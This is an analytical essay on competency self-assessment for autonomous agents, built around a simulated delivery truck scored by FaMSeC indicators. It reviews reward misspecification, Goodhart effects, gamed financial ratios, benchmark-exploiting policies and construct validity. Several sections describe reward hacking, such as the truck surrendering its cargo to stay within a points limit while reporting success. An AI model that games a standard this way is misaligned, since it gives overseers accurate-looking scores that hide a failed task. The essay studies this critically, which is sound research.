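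This method also explains why the agent is cautious when the standard is easy and reckless when it is hard. At the final value of λ, the agent acts as if each point of shortfall mattered λ times as much as each point of excess, and λ is above 1 for an easy standard and below 1 for a hard one. In the example with a threshold of 500, λ is about 0.0065, so a point of shortfall counts for less than a hundredth of a point of excess.

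Caporin, Costola and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Ab)Use of Omega?*, prove a related result for two funds whose returns have the same mean and the same symmetric type of distribution but different volatility. Omega ranks the steadier fund higher if the threshold is below the mean, ranks the more volatile fund higher if it is above the mean, and ties them if it equals the mean. A risk-averse investor would choose the steadier fund in all three cases. In their simulations, one extra percentage point of return made up for one extra point of volatility when the threshold was zero, and for four extra points when it was 10 per cent.

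Kazemi and colleagues doubted that the gambling case would matter much in practice, because investors usually set the threshold below the mean. Caporin and colleagues accept that the case may look unrealistic when someone compares two funds, but say it is frequent when a program searches through all available assets. It should be common in self-assessment, because the evaluator sets the standard without knowing what the agent can do, and one purpose of the report is to identify tasks beyond the agent's ability.

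### Aiming only to pass

Israelsen and colleagues cite several applications of FaMSeC that count only passes and failures. In these cases, if P is the probability of passing, the indicator I_O with k = 1 is P − (1 − P), or 2P − 1, so an agent that maximises I_O maximises its chance of passing.

Ordinary solvers can optimise a competency standard without modification, because turning the standard into a reward function takes very little work. *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (2018) states the standard result that the probability of reaching a target state equals the undiscounted total reward in a slightly altered MDP, which in effect gives the agent 1 point for reaching the target and nothing otherwise.

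*Enhanced Q-Learning Approach to Finite-Time Reachability with Maximum Probability* (2023) does something similar for networks of on-off variables that change partly at random. The learning agent receives +1 for bringing the network to the desired state by a deadline, −1 for missing the deadline and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, its expected return is 2P − 1, where P is the probability of reaching the state in time. This is the pass-or-fail version of the competency indicator. The reward is sensible for this problem because the only aim is to reach the state in time.

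Other versions add a disaster to avoid. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, study a process that has to reach a target set of states before it enters a "cemetery" set. They also turn this into a problem of maximising an expected total reward. One application is an investor who wants to reach a certain level of wealth without first falling below a minimum. For the truck, the target would be the destination and the cemetery would be capture.

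The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage analysed the gambler's version of this problem in the 1960s. Suppose a gambler has 100 chips, needs 200, and can place even-money bets that win 18 times out of 38, as in American roulette. Staking everything at once succeeds 47 per cent of the time. Betting one chip at a time until the gambler has 200 or none succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, because the casino's small advantage accumulates over many bets. Dubins and Savage proved that in such unfavourable games no strategy beats bold play, always staking either everything or just enough to reach the target.

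If the odds are reversed, so that the gambler wins 20 bets out of 38, caution is better. Betting one chip at a time almost always reaches the target, while a single large bet succeeds only 53 per cent of the time. So an agent that maximises its chance of passing can be bold or timid, depending on how the task's difficulty compares with the standard.

When only passes count, the size of a failure doesn't matter. A truck that needs a return of 500 can't get it after six steps on the road, because even immediate delivery would return only 400. From then on, late delivery and capture count equally as failures, so the truck has no reason to keep avoiding the gang.

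The pass-or-fail version also lets an agent get a high score by gambling. When I_O takes account of margins, fair bets can bring a negative score close to 0 but never above it, because the sign depends on the mean. The pass-or-fail version has no such limit. In the last row of the table, the agent has turned a certain loss of 1 point into a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 199. The mean is still −1, but the score has risen from −1 to 0.98, which a dispatcher would read as strong confidence.

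### How fund managers raise their scores

Fund managers have long had a reason to make trades that raise summary measures of their performance, because investors judge them by those measures. The best known is the Sharpe ratio, which divides a fund's average return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of its returns. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) describes how managers can raise the Sharpe ratio and related measures with option-like strategies, and derives the strategies that raise the ratio the most.

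*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (2002) makes the general point that an agent judged by a measure has an incentive to game it. According to the 2007 journal version, gaming can substantially affect popular measures even when trading is expensive.

*Omega and Sharpe ratio* (2019) discusses a correspondence between the two ratios when returns follow an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the normal distribution. This doesn't prove that managers can game Omega in the same way, because option-like strategies tend to make returns lopsided. But managers can raise Omega without skill through a simple trade. A manager with equal chances of +25 and −5 could agree to pay 15 if the result is good and receive 15 if it is bad. The result is then always +10, and I_O rises from 2/3 to 1. The investor may welcome the safer fund, but the manager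 has become no better at choosing investments.

Maximising Omega can also lead to large risks when the threshold is low enough to beat. Bernard, Vanduffel and Ye (2019), in *Optimal strategies under Omega ratio*, show that maximising Omega has no proper solution in a standard model of continuous trading, and that trying to do so leads to excessive risk-taking. This is probably because such markets offer long-shot bets with no upper limit on the average payoff per unit staked, while an investor can lose no more than the stake. UPM can then grow without limit while LPM can't. Even with further restrictions, Bernard and colleagues found the best strategy very risky, and sometimes the same as that of an investor who cares only about the mean. The delivery truck is less exposed to this because its reward for a delivery has a fixed maximum.

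Under certain conditions, there is a measure that resists manipulation. The 2007 version of Goetzmann and colleagues' paper describes it as similar to the average of a power utility function over the fund's history. Each further gain adds less to this function, so a manager can't make up for a heavy loss with an equally large gain.

Even a sound measure doesn't guarantee a sound payment scheme. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* concludes that unskilled managers can game any scheme meant to reward superior performance, even if investors delay payments, claw back bonuses or impose penalties. Unskilled managers can collect a sizeable share of the fees intended for skilled ones. The result concerns people who choose whether to imitate skill, so it applies to software only by analogy. The closest parallel is probably a supplier that gets paid when its truck scores well.

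### Solver quality and a weak reference

A high score for solver quality (I_S) can come from a good candidate or from a poor trusted solver. Suppose the candidate's mean return is 200, its returns do not overlap with the trusted solver's, and returns in training ranged over 2,000 points. With the version of the formula that fits the published figures, the same candidate policy scores 0.19 against a trusted solver that averages 600 and 1.66 against one that averages 0.

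Israelsen and colleagues recognise this in part. They point out that no candidate can score above 1 if the trusted solver is optimal, so a score above 1 shows that the trusted solver has underperformed. In one of their tests, where the truck reached the junction it was aiming for only a quarter of the time, a candidate that looked 3 moves ahead did slightly better than a trusted solver that looked 8 ahead. But a weak trusted solver can also raise what should have been a score of 0.2 to 0.9, which doesn't look suspicious because it is still below 1.

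A designer can choose a weak reference without meaning to. For the randomly generated road networks, Israelsen and colleagues' appendix specifies a trusted solver that looked only 3 moves ahead. They chose it because it handled the widest variety of deliveries on modest computing power. On the 13-junction network, with somewhat different settings, solvers that shallow did much worse than a deeper one. A designer who compared candidates with the 3-move solver could easily mistake mediocre planning for good planning.

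An agent can also raise this indicator by taking more risk. Suppose the trusted solver averages 600, the candidate averages 200, and both have a standard deviation of 100. With the same range of 2,000, the candidate scores 0.22. If the candidate takes more risk and its standard deviation rises to 400 while its mean stays at 200, its score rises to 0.36 because its returns overlap more with the trusted solver's.

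### When meeting the standard is enough

A defender of the agent could reply that it did what the evaluator asked. By Israelsen and colleagues' definition, a truck that meets the standard is competent, regardless of what else it could have achieved.

Maximising the chance of meeting the standard is right if the evaluator values all passes equally and considers all failures equally bad. Suppose the truck is carrying a transplant organ that the hospital can use only if it arrives within an hour. Arriving 20 minutes early brings no extra benefit, and arriving a minute late is as bad as losing the organ. The truck should then maximise its chance of arriving in time. If the safe road is certain to take too long, it should take the short cut, provided this endangers nobody else.

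If the evaluator values all passes equally but cares how bad a failure is, it is acceptable for an agent to settle for a bare pass, but not to gamble on passing at the risk of a worse failure. A bakery may not mind whether its doughnuts arrive at seven or half past, as long as they are there by eight, but it will still prefer doughnuts at ten past eight to none.

The reply is weaker when the evaluator uses the standard as a sign of wider ability. Engineers want a margin in case conditions are worse than they expected. With a threshold of 0, a truck that always takes nine steps and one that always takes four both pass. If roadworks add two steps to every route, the first truck's return falls to −100 and it fails, while the second still gets 400. Israelsen and colleagues similarly warn that a high probability of success may only be a high probability of barely succeeding. They say that whether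 this justifies confidence depends on the context and the standard.

The reply is hardest to defend when the agent maximises the version of I_O that takes account of margins. λ, which determines how heavily the agent weighs falling short, depends on the best policy the agent can find, so the evaluator has not chosen it. A dispatcher who raises the threshold from 399 to 401 wants two more points and probably does not realise that the truck will stop avoiding the gang.

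## How reward-based standards produce the problem by accident

An agent can pass a standard without being competent even if nobody trains it on that standard. Israelsen and colleagues give the condition in half a sentence: the standards rest only on rewards, and the agent's reward function happens to favour them. Written out as an argument, it runs:

1. The standard is a function of the written reward.
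2. The written reward departs from the intended one in states that the agent can reach.
3. The optimiser finds those states.
4. So the competency indicator can rise while competence falls.

The surrendering truck follows this pattern. Suppose its destination is 30 steps away and the dispatcher's standard is to lose no more than 1,500 points, so z* = −1,500. That limit is sensible if the dispatcher had 25-step routes in mind, because a clean delivery over 25 steps returns −1,500. Delivery after 30 steps returns −2,000, so its outcome assessment score, I_O, is −1, while immediate surrender returns −1,000 and scores 1.

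The table shows what happens under other standards. In the last row, a delivery scores 1 and a failure scores 0, with z* at 0.8.

| Standard | I_O for immediate surrender | I_O for certain delivery after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lose no more than 500 points | −1 | −1 |
| Lose no more than 1,500 points | 1 | −1 |
| Lose no more than 2,500 points | 1 | 1 |
| Deliver in 80% of runs | −1 | 1 |

Surrender has a higher return than delivery, so any limit on lost points that passes the delivery also passes the surrender. The dispatcher therefore can't fix the standard by changing the limit.

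### Standards written in points

A standard does not have to be written in points. Most of the standards that Israelsen and colleagues suggest for the truck use other units, and one extension of their indicator ranks categories of outcomes without using a reward.

Rewards are convenient, though. Their worked examples of I_O for the truck use the total reward, with a threshold of 0. For solver quality, they considered three ways to compare solvers: the value each policy assigns to each state, the share of states and actions each policy covers, and the distribution of total rewards. Only the distribution of rewards worked for every type of solver. They allow for other outcomes but started with rewards, partly because solvers usually maximise them already, and this choice ties the standard to the reward function.

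Israelsen and colleagues also suggest that asking whether the truck reaches its goal within a time limit, uncaught, is equivalent to asking about its total reward. With the nominal rewards, this is true only for limits of up to 20 steps. Delivery in fewer than N steps returns more than 1,000 − 100N, and a capture returns −1,000 at best. If N is 20 or less, no capture can exceed the delivery threshold. If N is 25, the threshold is −1,500, and any capture in the first four steps exceeds it. Testing the equivalence only on short routes would not reveal this problem.

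Standards measured in other units can have the same fault. A standard for average trip length would also favour surrender if capture counted as the end of the trip. In one illustration, Israelsen and colleagues allow for this by giving runs that end in capture an arbitrarily large time.

### How often written rewards are wrong

Published work on self-driving cars gives little support to the idea that a well-checked reward function has no such states. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications. Most of the reward functions, and often all of them, failed the tests in the first three checks, which cover whether the reward includes hints about how to drive, ranks trips as people would, and tolerates more risk than people would accept.

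At least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded driving habits such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits are usually good, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

If a reward fails a sanity check, it disagrees with human judgement about some trip, but a trained car may never make that trip. Whether it does can depend on where people use it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes how a designer makes sure that the reward works in the training scenarios they have thought of, and the agent then meets new ones, such as a new type of terrain. For the truck, the new scenario is a longer road.

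A few errors in the reward can also be enough to cause the problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test with three small, randomly generated MDPs. In each one, the researchers added a bonus to the reward for three combinations of state and action. The optimal policies under the altered rewards ranked at the 12th, 17th and 19th percentiles of true return. The researchers chose the size of the bonus to produce poor results, so the test doesn't show how often three errors would do this by chance.

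A designer can look for such errors with a metric proposed in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). It compares a person's preferences with those implied by the reward function, where each option is a set of possible runs and their probabilities. The metric could expose the truck's loophole if someone asked the dispatcher to compare surrender with a 30-step delivery, but would miss it if every comparison came from short routes. It can also mislead if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

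### How much optimisation it takes

Real solvers approximate, so an agent may never find the states where its reward is wrong. How much optimisation it takes to find them is a question about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the principle in small MDPs, including grids, branching trees and networks with random transitions. For each MDP, they drew two reward functions at random and treated one as the intended reward. They made ten written rewards by blending in increasing amounts of the other, then optimised each with increasing strength.

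As optimisation of the wrong reward grew stronger, the intended return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. Both the intended and the wrong reward functions were random, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often designers go wrong.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall with geometry. Each policy is a point in the space of visit counts, and the available policies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function is an arrow pointing in the direction its return rises fastest. Inside the solid, the optimiser can move straight along the written reward's arrow, and the intended return also rises if the angle between the two arrows is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along the surface, and the new direction may lower the intended return. This can happen at every face the path meets. A fall becomes more likely as the angle between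 the arrows grows and as optimisation continues.

The truck on its 30-step route shows the same rise and fall. The intended return again deducts 10 points per step, and the dispatcher accepts a loss of up to 1,500 written points.

| Policy | Written return | Intended return | I_O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost truck that the gang catches after 30 steps | −4,000 | −1,300 | −1 |
| Certain delivery | −2,000 | 700 | −1 |
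| Immediate surrender | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1 |

An optimiser that moved down this table would raise the written return with each row. The indicator would stay at −1 while the truck learned to deliver, then rise to 1 when it learned to surrender.

Using a weak solver doesn't necessarily prevent this. On this route, a solver that adds up the rewards for only the next 11 to 29 steps finds the loophole but never counts the reward for delivery.

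Short-sightedness helped a little in the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues. In separate runs that varied only the discount factor, the fitted average loss of intended return rose from about 0.3 per cent of the range between the worst and best policies for the most short-sighted agents to about 1 per cent for the most far-sighted. Both losses were small, and the correlation was weak (0.07).

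They also worked out how far an agent can safely optimise if the designer knows a maximum angle θ between the written and intended rewards. The optimiser should stop when the gain in written return, per unit of distance moved in the space of visit counts, falls below sin θ times its greatest possible value. For an angle of 30 degrees, the threshold is half that value. This rule prevented every fall in their experiments. It also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the intended return on average, depending on the type of environment, because it guards against every reward function within the angle. If the true angle is larger than the designer believes, the guarantee no longer holds.

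A reward that is accurate on average offers less protection than it seems to. Developers often train language models on a reward estimated from people's choices between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the estimate may fit those choices well, but optimisation can still concentrate on answers that the estimate greatly overrates. The paper lists the conditions for safely optimising an imperfect reward among the field's open problems.

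Some exploits need no learning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested the rewards for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, using two scripts. One script hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as high-scoring learned policies.

### When the score rises and competence falls

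An agent may exploit a wrong reward without raising its indicator. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any two reward functions are hackable if policies can be random, but their theorem concerns expected returns. I_O depends on the whole distribution of returns, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. For example, suppose one truck delivers after 4 steps in half its runs and the gang catches it after 12 steps in the other half. A second truck delivers after 12 steps in half its runs and the gang catches it after 4 steps in the other half. Both trucks have a mean return of −800, but with a threshold of 0, I_O is −0.57 for the first and −1 for the second.

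A weaker result does follow, because the sign of I_O depends only on whether the mean return is above the threshold z*. If a policy change moves the mean written return from below z* to above it and lowers the intended return, I_O goes from negative to positive while competence falls. This is one exact way a reward function can "happen to favour" a standard. If both means are on the same side of z*, I_O may rise, fall or stay the same.

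A reward-based standard can produce the problem by accident even without a surrender. On the 10-step route described earlier, leaving at once had a higher mean written return than waiting (−300 against −575), but it led to fewer deliveries (80 per cent of runs against 95) and a lower intended return. If the dispatcher's standard is to lose no more than 400 points, leaving at once scores 0.19 and waiting scores −1. If the standard is to deliver in 90 per cent of runs, leaving at once scores −0.38 and waiting scores 0.36.

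Part of FaMSeC's design makes this kind of error more likely. Israelsen and colleagues say that, ideally, the value function V and the meta-utility M, from which the indicator comes, should be congruent. For any two policies i and j,

Vᵢ ≥ Vⱼ if and only if Mᵢ ≥ Mⱼ

The requirement is reasonable when the reward is right, because a higher score then means the agent is better at what the user wants. When the reward is wrong, a congruent indicator repeats every mistake in the reward's ranking of policies, so it would have to rate surrender above the 30-step delivery. It would also rank policies by their expected return, so the theorem would apply to it after all. The partial-moment ratio is only loosely congruent, so it may occasionally avoid an error, but only by luck.

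Israelsen and colleagues suggest using congruence to test a proposed indicator. The tester starts with an agent known to be competent, makes its policy worse, and checks whether the indicator's score falls along with the value. A truck that delivers reliably on 10-step routes could pass this test and still surrender on a 30-step one.

Two of Israelsen and colleagues' own results show how the reward affects the indicators. In the first, they calculated I_O for a truck with an optimal policy on three road networks, using total reward and a threshold of 0. The score rose as the networks offered more ways to escape the gang. But because the penalty for time on the road makes the optimal policy riskier, they conclude that the score captures only the truck's ability to reach its goal quickly, not its ability to evade capture. With the nominal rewards, a truck that always delivers after 12 cautious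 steps earns a total reward of −200 and scores −1. By contrast, the truck in the first section, which delivered after four steps in 80 per cent of runs and lost its cargo in the rest, scored 0.33 at the same threshold.

The policy was optimal, so this was not a solver error. Removing the penalty would not be a simple fix. Israelsen and colleagues note that it would make a consistent threshold harder to choose.

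In the other result, the truck with a search depth of 1 scored 0.83 for solver quality on the 45-junction network, beating trucks that looked 4 to 19 moves ahead. Those trucks may have lost points by hesitating. In this test, a truck lost 200 points for each step and 2,000 for a capture, so ten steps again carried the same penalty as a capture.

The indicator may have penalised caution here, although Israelsen and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. If the hesitant trucks escaped more often, a dispatcher who cared most about the cargo would have ranked them above the truck with a search depth of 1. If the gang caught them anyway, their low scores were justified. Comparing capture rates would show which happened.

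The size of the fall in competence also matters, but the indicator doesn't reflect it. The truck that leaves too early on the 10-step route is suboptimal but still useful to its owner, and it scores 0.19 under the 400-point standard. Surrender is worse than cancelling the trip, yet it scores a perfect 1 under the 1,500-point standard. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic only if it undoes much of what makes the present state of the world good for people, such as the benefits of past human effort, so stolen doughnuts are far from catastrophic.

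### Adjusting the reward until the behaviour passes

Designers usually revise a reward function after first writing it. All eight teams that replied to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error, based on how the trained agents behaved. Knox and colleagues treat this as a warning sign because designers seldom examine the consequences of such tuning. They recommend changing the main reward only to measure outcomes better.

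Suppose the truck's designer changes only the penalty per step, c, and the dispatcher's limit stays at a loss of 1,500 points. On the 30-step route, delivery passes the standard when c is below about 83, but it beats surrender only when c is below about 67. If the designer lowers the penalty to 75 so that a 30-step delivery would pass, the truck still surrenders.

The truck scores 1 whether it surrenders, when c is above 67, or delivers, when c is below 67, so a designer who watches only the score has no reason to change anything. Watching the truck itself would reveal the surrender, but only on a route long enough to cause it.

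Software can now do this tuning. In the systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares, a language model typically writes candidate reward functions, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the system evaluates the results. The language model then revises the rewards. In one round of a system called Eureka, the language model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. The arm succeeded 89 per cent of the time when trained on the best function and never when trained on the worst. The system kept the best function and revised it. The paper suggests that later rounds mostly adjust the weights of existing terms, much as human designers do.

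Several of these systems choose between candidate reward functions by a benchmark score, which acts as an external standard. The learning algorithm never receives that score, but the selection favours reward functions whose policies score well. In the humanoid tasks, the benchmark is a reward function that people wrote, so the tuned reward and the standard can share a loophole without anyone intending it.

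Of 67 learned policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. An agent with an odd gait may still complete its task, but FaMSeC's definition of competence includes how an agent behaves as well as what it achieves. Clearer evidence comes from a simulated care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch, which scored well on the benchmark reward while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

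The raters were two of the paper's authors. Their ratings of whether the robot had completed its task had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark scores on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 on the care tasks and 0.26 on the humanoid ones. Some of the disagreement may be rater error, because a video doesn't show contact force and makes speed hard to judge when the gait is poor. But a benchmark score can track human judgement fairly well when success is easy to see, as on Meta-World.

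## Why the agent's self-assessment stops being valid

The surrendering truck predicts its own score accurately. On the 30-step route it forecasts a loss of 1,000 points, which is within the dispatcher's limit of 1,500, and it then loses exactly 1,000. Its report still misleads the dispatcher, who wanted to know whether the doughnuts would arrive.

### Competence, calibration and validity

Calibration is how closely the probabilities an agent states match how often the events happen. Validity is how well a self-assessment measures the competence it is meant to measure. Both are properties of the truck's report on its competence, not of the competence itself.

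All eight combinations are possible on the 30-step route, where delivery breaks the limit and surrender doesn't. In the table, a truck is competent if it delivers.

| The report is | Competent truck, which always delivers | Incompetent truck, which always surrenders |
|---|---|---|
| calibrated and valid | 100% chance of delivery | 0% chance of delivery |
| valid but not calibrated | 70% chance of delivery | 30% chance of delivery |
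| calibrated but not valid | 0% chance of staying within the limit | 100% chance of staying within the limit |
| neither | 30% chance of staying within the limit | 70% chance of staying within the limit |

A dispatcher who chose the truck with the higher chance of staying within the limit would send the one that surrenders. Better calibration makes this worse by widening the gap in favour of the wrong truck from 40 to 100 percentage points.

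Poor calibration is also easier to repair. If a truck forecasts a 70 per cent chance of delivery and always delivers, anyone who keeps a record of deliveries can correct the forecast. A record of points lost would only confirm the surrendering truck's report.

### What the score is evidence of

Psychologists developed the idea of validity for tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. The thing a test is meant to measure is called a construct. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe construct validity as how far a score supports claims about the construct. They warn that if validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

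*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains in a primer on measurement theory that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, not of the test itself. A forecast that the truck will stay within 1,500 points is valid for predicting its total reward, but invalid if a dispatcher reads it as a sign that the truck can deliver.

The primer describes two threats to validity, and both apply to the truck. A test can leave out part of the construct, as the truck's reward leaves out damaged doughnuts. A test can also be easy for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when a candidate in a test of skill at using AI can pass by copying the AI's answer. The truck can pass in a similar way by surrendering.

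The primer also describes the measurement theorist Michael Kane's approach, which treats validation as a chain of inferences. For the truck, the chain runs from simulated runs to a score, from that score to other runs on the same route, from there to the ability to deliver, and then to the decision to send the truck. The surrendering truck's score is correct, and it would get the same score in any further run. The third inference fails, because staying within the limit doesn't show that the truck can deliver.

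The dispatcher chose the limit as a stand-in for a delivery without undue delay, and a stand-in can be wrong. A report that applies the limit correctly may therefore not be valid, although one could argue that it is valid by definition because Israelsen and colleagues define competence relative to the evaluator's standard. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the link between what people can observe and the capability they care about as an assumption that needs its own evidence. Its main example is automated driving, where companies report crashes and disengagements (occasions when the automated system stops driving). Even an accurate low count doesn't show that a car is safe unless someone has established how the two are related, since a car that drove only on empty roads would also have a low count.

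Researchers have applied the same idea to AI benchmarks. Bean and colleagues worked with 29 experts to review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4 per cent of the benchmark articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Although 78.2 per cent defined what they set out to measure, almost half of those definitions were contested.

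A score can also measure something other than what its name suggests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that a common statistical method for extracting general abilities from benchmark results produced a dominant factor that appeared to represent model size. Similarly, the truck's score on long routes reflects how soon it ends the run.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) raises the question of validity for a well-known measure from the research organisation METR, which rates AI systems by how long people need for the tasks that the systems complete half the time. Readers may take this figure as a measure of software development ability, but that reading is valid only to the extent that the time a person needs for a task predicts its difficulty for an AI. Estimating the figure more precisely would not show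 how well it does.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence that would support such an interpretation. The test should cover the whole construct, correlate with an outside criterion, and agree with measures of related things but not of unrelated ones. For the truck, the obvious outside criterion is the number of deliveries.

Israelsen and colleagues offer some evidence of this type. They plotted their outcome assessment (I_O) and solver quality (I_S) scores for 341 road networks, with the result of one run on each, and found that successes were more common where both scores were high. They settled both formulas before making the plot, so they could not have tuned them to fit it. But they counted a run as a successful delivery if its total reward was at least 0, and they drew each result from the expected reward distribution for that network. Under the test's rewards,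 a truck that delivered after 11 steps would have ended with −200 points and counted as a failure. The plot therefore supports the scores as predictors of quick delivery in simulation, but it doesn't test them against an independent record of deliveries.

### The comparison with the Dunning-Kruger effect

Israelsen and colleagues distinguish between an agent's perceived competency and its actual competency. They point out that high self-confidence alone doesn't show that the self-assessment is valid or that the agent will keep performing at that level. They compare the problem with the Dunning-Kruger effect, a bias in which people with little competence in an area overestimate their ability in it. The psychologist David Dunning attributes this bias to the lack of knowledge itself, because people need knowledge of a subject to recognise how little they have.

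The comparison suits an agent with a poor model of the world, such as a truck that underestimates the speed of the motorcycles. The truck plans and simulates the trip using the same wrong speed, so one error causes both the bad plan and the unwarranted confidence.

Experience would correct the truck that misjudges the motorcycles, provided that truck updated its model, but it would give the surrendering truck no reason to change, because the surrendering truck does not overestimate anything.

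### Why the built-in safeguards miss a loophole

FaMSeC's two safeguards are the external standard and the cross-checks between indicators. Both can miss a loophole because the data behind the scores come largely from the agent's own model and reward.

The cross-checks work when the agent plans badly or misunderstands the world, but a loophole in the reward might not lower any of the scores.

The surrendering truck has an I_O of 1. If the trusted solver also surrenders, both solvers have the same returns and I_S shows parity. The model-validity indicator (I_M) compares the agent's model with logs of actual runs. Israelsen and colleagues note that if the evaluator takes the states, actions and rewards as given, this only requires checking the transition model, which predicts where each action leads. The truck's model correctly predicts that driving into the gang leads to capture. The logs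 don't cover the rest of the road network, so I_M could stay high even if the truck's model of those roads were wrong.

The indicator for historical performance (I_H) would help if the history recorded deliveries, but if it recorded only whether the truck stayed within the limit, every surrender would count as a past success. The indicator for alignment with user intent (I_A) is the only one meant to check whether the reward matches what the user wants, and it is still largely at the planning stage.

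Combining the indicators doesn't solve the problem. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that a summary could report the worst of the five, so that one poor score wouldn't be hidden in an average. But for the surrendering truck, the four indicators other than I_A could all look satisfactory, so the worst of them would too.

Setting the standard from outside stops the agent from changing the limit, but the truck that surrenders passes without changing it. Although the dispatcher chose the limit of 1,500, the truck's reward function determines how many points it loses by surrendering or delivering, so the standard is only partly independent of the agent.

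Israelsen and colleagues expect that finding evaluators who know enough to set good standards could be a major undertaking. They conclude that an agent can at best detect what its designers built it to look for. The truck's designers did not build it to look for a wrong penalty per step.

### Tracking the assumptions behind the design

In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) had designers write a small program, called an alignment checker, to test each assumption behind a robot's software. A checker might test whether the camera image is up to date or whether the wheels turn at the expected speed. They also added progress checkers, which measure things like the share of the distance the robot has covered.

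The robot combines these readings with its experience to predict how long the task will take:

predicted total time = time so far + planned remaining time × η

The factor η is the time the rest of the task took, divided by the time planned for it, at similar moments in past runs. Suppose a robot has 60 seconds to reach its charger, 20 have passed, and its planner expects the rest to take 30. If η is 1.2, the robot should arrive after 56 seconds. If η is 1.5, it should arrive after 65 seconds and fail. Each similar past moment gives its own value of η. The predicted chance of success is the share of these values, weighted by similarity, that put the arrival within the limit.

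Cao and colleagues tried the method on two simulated robots that navigated mazes and a real one that arranged blocks. The method generally predicted success and failure well, but they note that predictions based only on alignment checkers can fail if the designer overlooks an assumption, a checker malfunctions, or the training data don't include the type of failure.

In one maze run, motor damage made the robot drive in circles. It detected the broken assumptions but kept predicting success for a long time, because its training data contained only milder faults. In another test, a person moved a block away whenever the block-arranging robot reached for it. The predictor that used only alignment checkers still predicted success, because one checker malfunctioned and the training data had no examples of this interference. After about 30 to 40 seconds, the predictors that used progress checkers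 predicted that the robot would probably fail.

Cao and colleagues admit that identifying every assumption can be infeasible. Self-assessment also takes considerable effort. In one of the maze studies, it required more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the software that drove the robot.

A loophole can defeat this method even when every checker works, because the method takes the performance standard as given. If a designer applied it to the truck with the 1,500-point limit, the planned loss from surrender would be 1,000 points, and past surrenders would have lost exactly that. With η equal to 1, the predicted loss would also be 1,000 points, and the predicted chance of success would be 100 per cent. A progress checker would show that the truck had covered none of the distance. But the same would be true of every past surrender, and all of those met the standard, so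 the truck would learn to associate making no progress with success.

The robots in the maze study could not have passed this way, because their standard required them to reach a charger within a time limit. Cao and colleagues also suggest that future versions check whether current conditions fall within the robot's training experience. Such a check might have flagged a 30-step route as unfamiliar to a truck trained on short routes, but it would not have identified the reward as the problem.

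### What the Brier score measures

Israelsen and colleagues want objective measures of how accurate self-assessments are, and the one they describe in most detail is the Brier score. Suppose an agent makes N forecasts. Let p be the stated probability of an event in each case, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average squared error:

BS = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

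A perfect Brier score is 0, and higher scores are worse. If a truck forecasts an 80 per cent chance of delivery for each of five trips and delivers on four, its squared error is 0.04 for each delivery and 0.64 for the failure. The total is 0.80, and dividing by five trips gives a Brier score of 0.16. If it had forecast 95 per cent each time, its score would have been 0.1825.

If the event has a true probability q, the expected score for a forecast of p is

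(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² penalises a wrong probability. It is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The term q(1 − q) depends on how predictable the event is, and no forecast can reduce it. If evaluators use the score only to check forecasts, not to train the agent, the agent has no reason to make the event more predictable.

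The table gives expected scores for several trucks.

| What the truck does | What it forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers in 99% of runs | 99% chance of delivery | 0.01 |
| Delivers in 80% of runs | 80% chance of delivery | 0.16 |
| Delivers in 80% of runs | 95% chance of delivery | 0.18 |
| Delivers in 20% of runs | 20% chance of delivery | 0.16 |
| Always surrenders | 100% chance of staying within the limit | 0 |
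| Always surrenders | 0% chance of delivery | 0 |

A truck that delivers in 80 per cent of runs and one that delivers in 20 per cent get the same Brier score if both forecast their success rates correctly. The surrendering truck gets a perfect score and never delivers. Israelsen and colleagues warn that the Brier score doesn't show whether an agent does its task well.

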